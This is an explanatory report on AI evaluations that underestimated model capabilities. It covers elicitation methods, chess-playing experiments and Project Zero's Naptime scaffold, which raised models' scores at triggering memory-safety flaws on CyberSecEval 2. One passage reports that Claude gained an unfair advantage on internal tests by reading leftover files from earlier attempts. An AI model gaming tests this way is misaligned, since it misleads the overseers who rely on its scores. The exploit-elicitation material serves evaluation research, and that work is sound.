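# Evaluations later shown to have underestimated what AI models could do

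## What an evaluation score measures, and when it counts as an underestimate

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It consists of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a way of scoring the results. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and one scoring rule, which many testers share so that they can compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as standardized tests for AI. Companies, researchers and governments rely on the scores to judge what language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can and cannot yet do.

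Some of those scores were far too low. Other testers later gave the same model the same tasks, changed something about the test, and got a much higher result. This can happen because a score measures ability only indirectly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability is an inference, which relies on assumptions about how capability turns into correct answers.

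### How one task becomes a score

A model can score zero on a question it is fully able to answer. For example, a tester might give a model a file of monthly temperatures from 40 weather stations and ask which station warmed most between 1990 and 2020, and by how much. The right answer is Harwick, by 1.87 degrees.

An evaluation can go wrong because of the prompt, the text that the model receives. If the prompt omits that the file records a missing reading as −999, the model will include those values in its average. Testers also word the same task differently. The research group Epoch AI found a different prompt template in each of several popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and a randomness setting varied, but the test has only 198 questions, so the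 difference could be chance.

The weather file holds nearly 15,000 readings, so the model also needs a way to calculate. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. A model in a scaffold is called an agent if it acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions. The weather task is easy with a scaffold that runs Python code, but without one the model has to do thousands of sums in prose. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

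Limits on memory and run length are a separate problem. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. If the model notices early on that two columns of the file are swapped, and the scaffold later deletes the oldest text to make room, the model loses that discovery. A run can also hit a limit on tokens, time or computing power before the model has finished. Epoch AI found that one open model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and that some of the companies hosting it allow fewer.

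Suppose the model gets through all this and writes "Harwick warmed most, by 1.87 °C." A small program then has to find the answer in that text, and if it searches for a line beginning "Answer:", it finds nothing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats, which can be difficult to follow. They advise testers to measure the ability to follow a format separately and to allow retries.

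The grader, a program or person, then marks the final output right or wrong. A grader that compares text character by character will reject "1.870" if the key has "1.87". Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. The key may also be wrong if its author forgot about the −999s, in which case only a model that makes the same mistake will pass.

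Finally, the mark goes into an average, where nobody can tell whether a failure was the model's own. Some marks don't reflect an answer at all. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies and counted failed requests as wrong answers, the same model scored substantially lower on companies that refused requests for arriving too fast. Epoch normally reruns such requests for its published results. The software that does all of this, from the scaffold to the grader, is called the harness.

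Running the test again helps less than one might hope. Averaging comes from classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that cancels out over many tries. Jo and Wilson argue that this suits people better than AI models, and propose something closer to:

observed score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Repetition shrinks only the last term. A scaffold that throws away the model's notes throws them away on every run.

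### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Random error matters all the same, because a model can produce a different answer each time. Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task, its pass@20, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A tester who tries once will most likely report a failure, even though twenty tries would most likely produce a success.

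*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made the metric familiar. On 164 short Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The true p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the 200 include a correct one.

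The 10% example doesn't apply to every benchmark score, because a benchmark's pass@k is the average of a separate curve for each task, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains. If a model has a 10% chance on each of ten tasks, its pass@20 is 88%. If it always solves one of the ten and never the others, its first-try score is also 10%, but more attempts don't raise it. Codex fell between these two cases. If every problem had been equally hard for it, its 28.8% success rate would have risen to practically 100% within a hundred attempts. The formula also requires attempts to be independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so twenty attempts that all lack the same necessary tool are hardly better than one.

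Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the oracle chose from a hundred. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A user who could not recognise a correct program would therefore have missed most of the gain from repeated attempts.

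Such a user needs a verifier, a way to check whether an attempt succeeded without knowing the answer in advance. Someone trying to crash a program has one, because they can see whether the program crashes. The weather task has none, so if a model returns twenty different stations, the user can't tell which one warmed most. A high pass@k is therefore strong evidence of usable ability where a verifier exists and rather weak evidence elsewhere.

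### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If the model names Harwick and 1.87 after doing the calculation, it can do the task with that scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success sets a lower bound on a model's capability but failure sets no upper bound, because a model that fails may succeed with a new scaffold or further training. GPT-4 Turbo did so on a software-security benchmark when it was given Project Naptime's scaffold.

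The success has to be genuine, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question or a copied solution does not count. Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through files left over from earlier attempts. The company's staff regularly read trajectories, the full records of single attempts, and do not accept a score until somebody has read some of them.

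Repeated failures can be evidence that a model lacks a capability, if there are enough of them. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as a statistical hypothesis, testing whether k successes in n independent attempts are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below some threshold. A model with a 10% success rate will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Ruling out a 10% rate at the customary 5% level takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. They found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities relied on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

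But this arithmetic accounts only for chance. If the answer parser is broken, testers learn nothing about the model from 299 failures. Anthropic advises testers that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. A longer run of failures therefore makes the statistics look better but also gives testers more reason to check the test.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the tester has worked to get it to succeed. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or settings, is called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at whatever a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with comparable effort, and concedes that some further improvement will always be possible. Apollo Research (2024), which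 tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls proper elicitation an unsolved research question. Nearly every score would be an underestimate if it were compared with the best imaginable elicitation, so the term is useful only if it is defined more narrowly.

### Same model, same tasks

Under a stricter definition, a score was an underestimate if the same model later scored higher on the same tasks and only the measurement had changed.

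An experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, clearly meets this condition. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six computing-resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Success rates rose as the limits loosened. The tighter limits had caused failures unrelated to the model.

Many comparisons are harder to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how weak testing conditions might compound until only about 12% of a leading system's performance is left. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that four of the factors in that calculation also involve a change of model. Their scaffold factor, for instance, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the scaffold. Often the information needed for a fair comparison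 is missing. They found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on models with a switchable reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

Two scores on the same benchmark may not come from the same tasks, since one benchmark name can cover several sets. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes some tasks and withholds others, which it calls semi-private because model providers receive them during testing. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in the first ARC-AGI benchmark and harder in the third, so a score on the public tasks can't show that a semi-private score was too low.

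A higher score after further training doesn't by itself show that the earlier score was an underestimate, because training can add an ability as well as uncover one. For example, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the Python problems in the Codex paper. That score was correct, even though Codex, a different model that OpenAI made by training such models on code, solved 28.8%. Google DeepMind counts further training as elicitation, which is too broad for this report but makes sense for someone worried about what a thief could do with a stolen model.

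Where the comparison holds, the correction can come from better elicitation, repairs to the tasks or graders, or reanalysis. Better elicitation changes how the model runs. For example, the tester adds Python to the weather task, and the model produces a new, correct answer. Repairs change the test, as when the tester fixes the answer key, and sometimes the tester only has to mark the old answers again. Reanalysis keeps the answers and marks but changes the calculation, for example by leaving crashed runs out of the average.

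Better elicitation shows that a model can do more under better conditions, but the old score may still be accurate for the original conditions. Repairing a grader shows that the old score was wrong even for those conditions, and it casts doubt on every other model's score on the same tasks. Repair and reanalysis can also lower scores. Testers sometimes make several changes at once, so the total gain can't be attributed to any one of them. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, for example, Anthropic both fixed the grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold.

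### The model alone, or the model with its tools

When the weather model solves its task with Python, the credit could go to the model alone or to the model and Python together. Anthropic takes the second view of agents in general, holding that testing an agent means testing the model and its scaffold together. People who run benchmarks disagree about how much of that combination the score should reflect.

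ARC Prize has long preferred a bare harness (its term for a scaffold) that is the same for everyone. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a custom-built system. It has good evidence that a high score can reflect the human work rather than the model's intelligence. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

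OpenAI objects that a bare setup is a choice like any other. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation, and that testers should use the settings people use in practice. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly accepts this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

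ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels. The gap can be large. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at the same reasoning effort, the model scores 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. When Astra could also write and run code, ARC Prize treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

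Epoch AI sensibly argues that a standardized scaffold is usually enough for comparing models with one another, but that finding out what the best systems can do requires testing the leading products, which makes the results somewhat harder to reproduce. On that view, Astra's score of 62.7% is a good measure of how it compares with its rivals under identical conditions. The score becomes an underestimate when someone quotes it as the most Astra can do.

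## Chess: how the notation in the prompt changed the result

Grant Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess bot with GPT-4 and reported that it could not play chess. Slatton then gave a different OpenAI model the record of a game and let it continue the text, and that model played like a good club player. Because the two reports involve different models, they are weaker evidence than they seem that the wrong prompt can hide a model's skill, but later experiments that varied the prompt for a single model also suggest that it can.

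### Elo ratings and PGN

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict how two players will score against each other. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

A chess player is expected to score half the points against an equally rated opponent, 76% against one rated 200 lower, and 91% against one rated 400 lower. To rate a language model, testers have it play opponents of known strength and find the rating at which the expected scores add up to the points it won. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Most testers count an illegal move as a loss, sometimes after a second chance.

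A rating is meaningful only within one pool of players. The international chess federation FIDE and the websites Lichess and Chess.com each have their own pool, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ones. Many testers also use weakened versions of Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can beat at full strength, and the ratings of those versions are estimates. A difference of 50 or 100 points between two tests therefore means little.

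Portable Game Notation, or PGN, is a text format for recording games. An unfinished record might look like this:

```
[White "Ivanova, Maria"]
[Black "Okafor, Daniel"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2710"]
[BlackElo "2665"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

The lines in brackets describe the game, and "1-0" means that White won. The numbered moves follow, with White's listed first. "e4" is a pawn move to the square e4, and "Nf3" is a knight move to f3. PGN doesn't show the board, so a reader has to play through the moves to know where the pieces are.

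Language models learn to predict how a text continues, so a model that has seen many such records should continue this one with a plausible third move for White, perhaps "Bb5". The tester adds that move and the opponent's reply to the record, then prompts the model again.

Chess tests also use two other notations. FEN describes a single position, square by square. UCI, which chess engines use, gives a move's starting and ending squares, so "e4" becomes "e2e4".

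### From a failed bot to 1800 Elo

Slatton had hoped to get GPT-4 to a rating of about 1000. He gave it detailed instructions and descriptions of the board, and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Somebody replied that Slatton should drop the descriptions and the reasoning, and keep the prompt close to a pure list of moves.

On 18 September 2023 Slatton gave a PGN record that imitated a grandmaster game to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. The public version of GPT-4 was a chat model, which OpenAI had trained further to answer messages in a conversation. With the PGN prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat Stockfish at a level of about 1700, lost respectably at about 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton put its rating at about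 1800. Another experimenter, whose results appear in the same thread, had it play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

These results don't show that Slatton's first report underestimated GPT-4, because the model had changed along with the prompt.

### Larger tests of the completion model

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess as a bot. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making several. Carlini also tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on several thousand Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. It solved one rated 2600 but failed some that Carlini considered trivial.

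The model came closest to making an illegal move because of a missing space. In PGN, kingside castling is "O-O" and queenside castling is "O-O-O". An opponent had castled kingside, and the prompt ended right after "O-O". The model continued with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran a more systematic comparison on a budget of $100. It covers 878 games by four OpenAI models, some against Stockfish and some against a program that picks legal moves at random. These are the results against Stockfish, with illegal moves counted as losses:

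| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | too weak to rate |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | too weak to rate |

The 16% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct makes it look less reliable than it was. Only 0.3% of its moves were illegal, but over a game of 50 moves that gives about a 14% chance of at least one error. In 53 of the 70 affected games, the error was writing "1-0" or the beginning of it, which declares that White has won, instead of a move. The model was nearly always playing Black at the time, and when Acher checked the positions with Stockfish, all but four were clearly lost, so the error usually amounted to resigning. Acher counted only eight cases in which the model tried to make a move the rules forbid.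 GPT-4's errors were mostly real violations of the rules, even though Acher's program corrected its incomplete pawn promotions but not those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The rating also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The completion model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Acher's overall estimate was 1750, give or take 50. By the Elo formula, a player at that level would score about 93% of the points against one at GPT-4's level.

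In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight extended the comparison to other companies' models in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. The post tested 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then more than a year old, did far better than all the others.

### One model, several prompts

So far every large difference has been between models, but some testers kept the model and changed only the prompt.

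Different sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position, so for each puzzle Carlini used a program to find a second sequence, legal but absurd, that ended in the same position. A player who looks only at the board would do equally well after either sequence, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did half as well after the absurd ones.

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a project from the 2023–24 winter round of the research programme MATS, studied the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which had finished only two legal games out of 30 against Stockfish in Acher's test. The project's experiments cut recorded games off at a random point and asked the model for the next move. Some prompts put the whole game so far into one message, while others split it into a conversation with one move per message. Among the prompts that reliably got a chess move in reply, the best led to illegal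 moves about 5% of the time and the worst slightly more than 25%.

That difference has a large effect over a whole game. If errors were independent, a model with a 5% error rate would get through 40 moves legally in about one game out of eight, compared with about one in 100,000 for a model with a 25% error rate.

It was also hard to predict which changes would help. Repeating the request for a move at the end of the message helped a lot, but adding a few sample answers, such as "Bb3", made the results much worse. Telling the model that it was playing White made almost no difference, even though it was playing Black in half the positions.

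The project also used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move left the position than Stockfish's own choice would have. With its best prompts, the chat model made far more illegal moves than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its legal moves were not clearly worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chat model simply couldn't play.

The experimenters then trained the chat model further on good chess moves, separately for each prompt. The differences among the single-message prompts largely disappeared, but the models that received one move per message stayed worse, and none became as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They concluded that even further training doesn't reveal the most a model can do if the format is bad. Commenters thought this went too far, since the training may have been too light. In a discussion under Dynomight's post, one reader understood a tweet by an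 OpenAI employee to mean that 100 training examples were enough to bring the chat model to the completion model's level. This conflicts with the experimenters' result, and it is hard to say why without the details behind the tweet.

*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises a follow-up by Dynomight, in which two changes to the prompt greatly improved the play of GPT-4o, a chat model. One change added three examples of a game position with a correctly written answer. The other had the model write out all the earlier moves before adding its own. With enough work on the prompt, GPT-4o became almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Nobody had retrained GPT-4o, so Dynomight's earlier, much lower result was an underestimate.

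In a later benchmark, *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani and colleagues gave models no record of earlier moves. Models could ask for a board drawn in text symbols and a list of legal moves, and had to answer in UCI. In 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, GPT-4o won one, drew 27 and lost two. The opponents differed from those in Dynomight's tests, and the release of GPT-4o may have differed too. Still, somebody who saw only the *LLM CHESS* result would conclude that GPT-4o could barely play.

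Some prompts raise the score by making the task easier. *ChessBench* (2026), a paper that names Claude.ai as its author, reports that adding a list of the legal moves to the prompt raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. With the list, the model no longer had to work out which moves were legal. Rewriting the same moves in another format gives no such help, so a higher score after that change is better evidence that the model already had the skill.

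### Why the notation matters

Slatton blamed chat training, and Acher called the gap between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the first solid evidence that such training makes a model worse at a well-defined problem. Acher's claim seems too strong. He concedes that outsiders don't know how the two models' training data differed, and text-davinci-003, also a completion model, was hopeless at chess. In other companies' model families, Dynomight found no comparable gap between chat models and base models, which have learned only to predict text. According to a comment in *Rauno's Shortform*, however, Dynomight gave the base models instructions when they needed a text to continue, so their scores may have been too low as well. But chat training clearly didn't erase GPT-4o's skill, because a better prompt restored most of it.

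The training data probably explains why OpenAI's models had the skill. OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Willison quotes, says that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this is why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. But the data can't explain why GPT-4 did so badly, since GPT-4 had learned from those games. The quoted passage is about GPT-4, so we can still only guess what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from.

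A third explanation is that the chat format makes it harder for a model to simply continue the text of a game, and that familiar patterns of text matter more to a model than to a person. A game split across a series of messages looks unlike the records in the training data, even though it contains the same moves. This explanation fits the single-model experiments best. It accounts for the gap in results between sending the game in one message and sending it in many. It also accounts for the success of having GPT-4o repeat the game, since the model then produces an unbroken list of moves and only has to add one more. It would also explain why Slatton's careful descriptions of the board didn't help. Acher tested GPT-4 by sending each move as a separate message, which worked worst for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the rating of 1305 may be too low.

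Finally, a model that predicts text may imitate the level of play in its prompt. When Carlini began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replied with the same move, as human players often do. gpt-3.5-turbo chose better moves in games between strong players than in games between weak ones. The absurd puzzle histories may have had the same effect, although Carlini notes that they could just have made the model lose track of the board. Acher found that changing the PGN header barely changed the rating (1752 against 1742), but both headers described players rated above 2600, so we can't infer what effect a header for two beginners would have.

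Carlini's results also count against one reader's suspicion, in a comment on Dynomight's post, that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. An engine built to win would not copy the Bongcloud, and it would not start playing half as well because the pieces had reached their squares through an unusual sequence of moves.

### How well models play in 2026

The best models now play better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and they no longer need a bare game record to do it. ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard, gives models the position in FEN, a drawing of the board in text characters and the list of moves so far, and asks for a move in UCI. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try before it forfeits the game. The ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes models from November 2026:

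| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

By the site's rough conversion, the leader would have a FIDE rating of about 2130, the level of a strong club player. Thirteen games are too few to be sure of the order at the top.

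The leaderboard rates GPT-4 at 6, far below Acher's estimate of 1305 and even below the 400 it assigns to a program that moves at random. Part of the reason is that Elo ratings handle forfeits poorly. A player rated 1305 should score more than 99% against one rated 400, but GPT-4 scored only 69% in Acher's games against a random mover because it lost 26 of 85 through illegal moves. The prompt probably contributed too. In Acher's test against Stockfish, 0.7% of GPT-4's moves were illegal, compared with 13% of its first attempts on the leaderboard.

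Newer models also get very different ratings from different testers. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating is 2730. ChessBenchLLM gives Gemini a similar rating but puts GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than 1587 at any effort setting. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported in April on a separate leaderboard where Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among reasoning models with 1869. Differences between rating pools may explain some of this variation, but they are unlikely to explain why the first two sources differ by nearly 500 points on GPT-5.6 Sol when their ratings for Gemini almost match.

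Language models become much better at chess with specialised training. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a neural network that already played chess at a nearly superhuman level, and trained the combination to explain its moves. It reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Because this is a new system with a chess expert built in, its rating is not evidence that testers have underestimated general models.

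## Finding software flaws: the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark and Project Naptime

In 2024, two security researchers at Google tested models on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which Meta had found every model weak. They let models write out their reasoning, run code and try repeatedly, and got much higher scores. These changes went much further than those in the chess experiments, where testers mostly changed how they presented the game to the model. On one group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.71. The improvement on another group is harder to interpret, because the headline figures also reflect a more sensitive crash detector, extra attempts and a comparison between two different models.

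### Memory-safety flaws

A running program stores its data items next to each other in memory. Suppose a program reserves space, called a buffer, for a 40-character name and then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A 60-character name fills the buffer and overwrites whatever comes after it. This is a buffer overflow, one of several kinds of memory-safety flaw. These flaws all involve a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't. Python checks lengths automatically, but in C and C++ the programmer has to write the checks.

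Often the program just crashes, but sometimes an attacker can choose the input so that the overwritten data changes what the program does. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input or program that uses it. Security researchers find many vulnerabilities with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and record which ones crash it.

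### Meta's test: one answer and no reasoning

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of security tests from Meta. One part measured whether models could exploit small programs with known flaws. Two of its six categories concerned memory safety: basic buffer overflows, and a more varied set that Google's researchers later called "advanced memory corruption".

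The programs were about 100 lines long. A generator wrote most of them at random, so that no model could have memorised the answers, and produced a working solution for each one to guarantee that it was solvable. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to overwrite a number stored next to the buffer. It got half a point for changing the number at all and a full point for changing it to a required value. The memory corruption tests gave no partial credit. Bhatt and colleagues asked each model several times and averaged the scores. The average estimates how well a single attempt does, which is a stricter measure than pass@k, where one success among k attempts is enough.

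The model received the whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a single field containing the input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Bhatt and colleagues at Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 didn't support JSON output.

These rules are harder on a language model than they may seem. A model produces its answer token by token and can build on any reasoning it writes down first. If it can't write out intermediate steps, it has to get the length and layout of an input right straight away. A human expert under the same rules would have to read the code once and dictate the exact input from memory.

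GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on the memory corruption tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had a long way to go and "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Hugging Face, the company that hosts the public leaderboard, repeated the conclusion to a wider audience in its announcement, *CyberSecEval 2*.

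Meta's design is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions with few resources. Bhatt and colleagues knew of work in which outside information had improved models' results on similar tasks, and deliberately stayed neutral about the system around the model. But their conclusion was about what models could do to computer security, and attackers can give a model any tools they like.

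### Project Naptime's principles and tools

Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, had been building a scaffold for vulnerability research called Naptime since mid-2023. Two team members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), thought Meta had posed the CyberSecEval 2 tasks in an unrealistically difficult way, and set out five principles for a better test.

The first principle was to give the model room to reason, because the researchers had consistently got more accurate results from long, explanatory answers. The second was to provide an interactive environment, where the model can observe the effect of its input and correct a near miss. The third was to provide specialised tools like those human researchers use, but simple enough not to overwhelm the model. The fourth was perfect verification, meaning that software should be able to check a proposed solution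 with certainty.

The last principle, on sampling, was to give a model many independent attempts. This kind of research involves trying out several hypotheses, and Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would do so within one attempt, but in practice this was very inefficient. Automatic verification makes many attempts practical because nobody has to read through the failures.

Naptime gives the model four tools:

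- The code browser shows the source of a chosen function and lists the places that use it. It restores nothing on this benchmark, where Meta's prompt already contained the whole file. Glazunov and Brand call it excessive for such small programs, but they built Naptime for large ones.
- The Python tool runs short scripts. The model can use it for exact calculations and to construct inputs that would be hard to type out correctly, so it no longer has to do arithmetic unaided.
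- The debugger runs the target program on an input, pauses at a chosen line and shows the values in memory. With it, the model can find out why an input failed.
- The reporter lets the model declare success, which triggers an automatic check, or give up when it is stuck.

Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand published the record of one GPT-4 attempt next to the single line of text that the same model had given under Meta's rules. In Naptime, GPT-4 read the functions one by one, noticed data being copied without a length check, and built an input in Python. The program rejected the input because GPT-4 had misunderstood its layout. GPT-4 then read the error message, rebuilt the input, and triggered the flaw on the second run, whereas Meta's test would have taken the first input as the final answer.

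### Buffer overflow: a large and genuine gain

Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's original prompt and then ran the same models in Naptime. They included two OpenAI models from Meta's paper and two Gemini models that Meta had left out. These are the buffer overflow scores, where "plain" means Meta's prompt without tools:

| Conditions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
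|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's paper | 0.02 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Plain, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Plain, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The headline claim of an improvement of up to 20 times (from 0.05 to 1.00) compares Meta's average for a single attempt with the best of at least ten Naptime attempts. The ratio can be lower or higher when both sides get the same number of attempts. With 20 attempts each, GPT-4 Turbo improved fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. With one attempt each, it improved about 35-fold over the rerun, or 14-fold over Meta's 0.05.

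A plain attempt is one short answer, while a Naptime attempt can run to 16 steps. Comparing 20 plain attempts with one Naptime attempt gives the model roughly the same number of turns in both conditions, and by that measure GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.20 to 0.71.

More plain attempts would not have closed the gap. Every success Glazunov and Brand saw in the plain runs earned only the half point, because the model changed the neighbouring number without setting it to the right value. They therefore expected the plain score to level off at about 0.50, however often the model tried. Half points alone could not produce the 0.71 that GPT-4 Turbo scored with a single Naptime attempt, so it must have solved some tasks completely. With ten Naptime attempts, it solved practically all of them.

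The half points in the plain runs also depended heavily on luck. To earn one, a model only needed an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. The GPT models varied their answers more than the Gemini models did, so they hit the range more often. With 20 attempts in the plain test, GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore scored far higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.19 against 0.02), but in Naptime it scored far lower (0.21 against 0.99). This suggests that a plain test can be unreliable even for ranking models.

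GPT-3.5 Turbo barely gained from Naptime, perhaps because it was too weak to use the tools. A model has to request the source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, all without a serious mistake, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to do this reliably. The prompt may also have lowered its score. Meta's prompt did not tell the model that the program had a memory flaw to exploit, and Glazunov and Brand had kept that omission in Naptime. When they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to get the full score, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report a test of it, so its Naptime score of 0.21 may well be an underestimate too.

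For GPT-4 Turbo, the buffer overflow result meets the strict definition of an underestimate, because the same model did far better on the same tasks. We can't tell which change mattered most, since Glazunov and Brand introduced written reasoning, tools and feedback together and published no runs with only one of them. A run of GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt and permission to reason in writing would have been useful, as that change is very easy to make.

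### Advanced memory corruption: several changes at once

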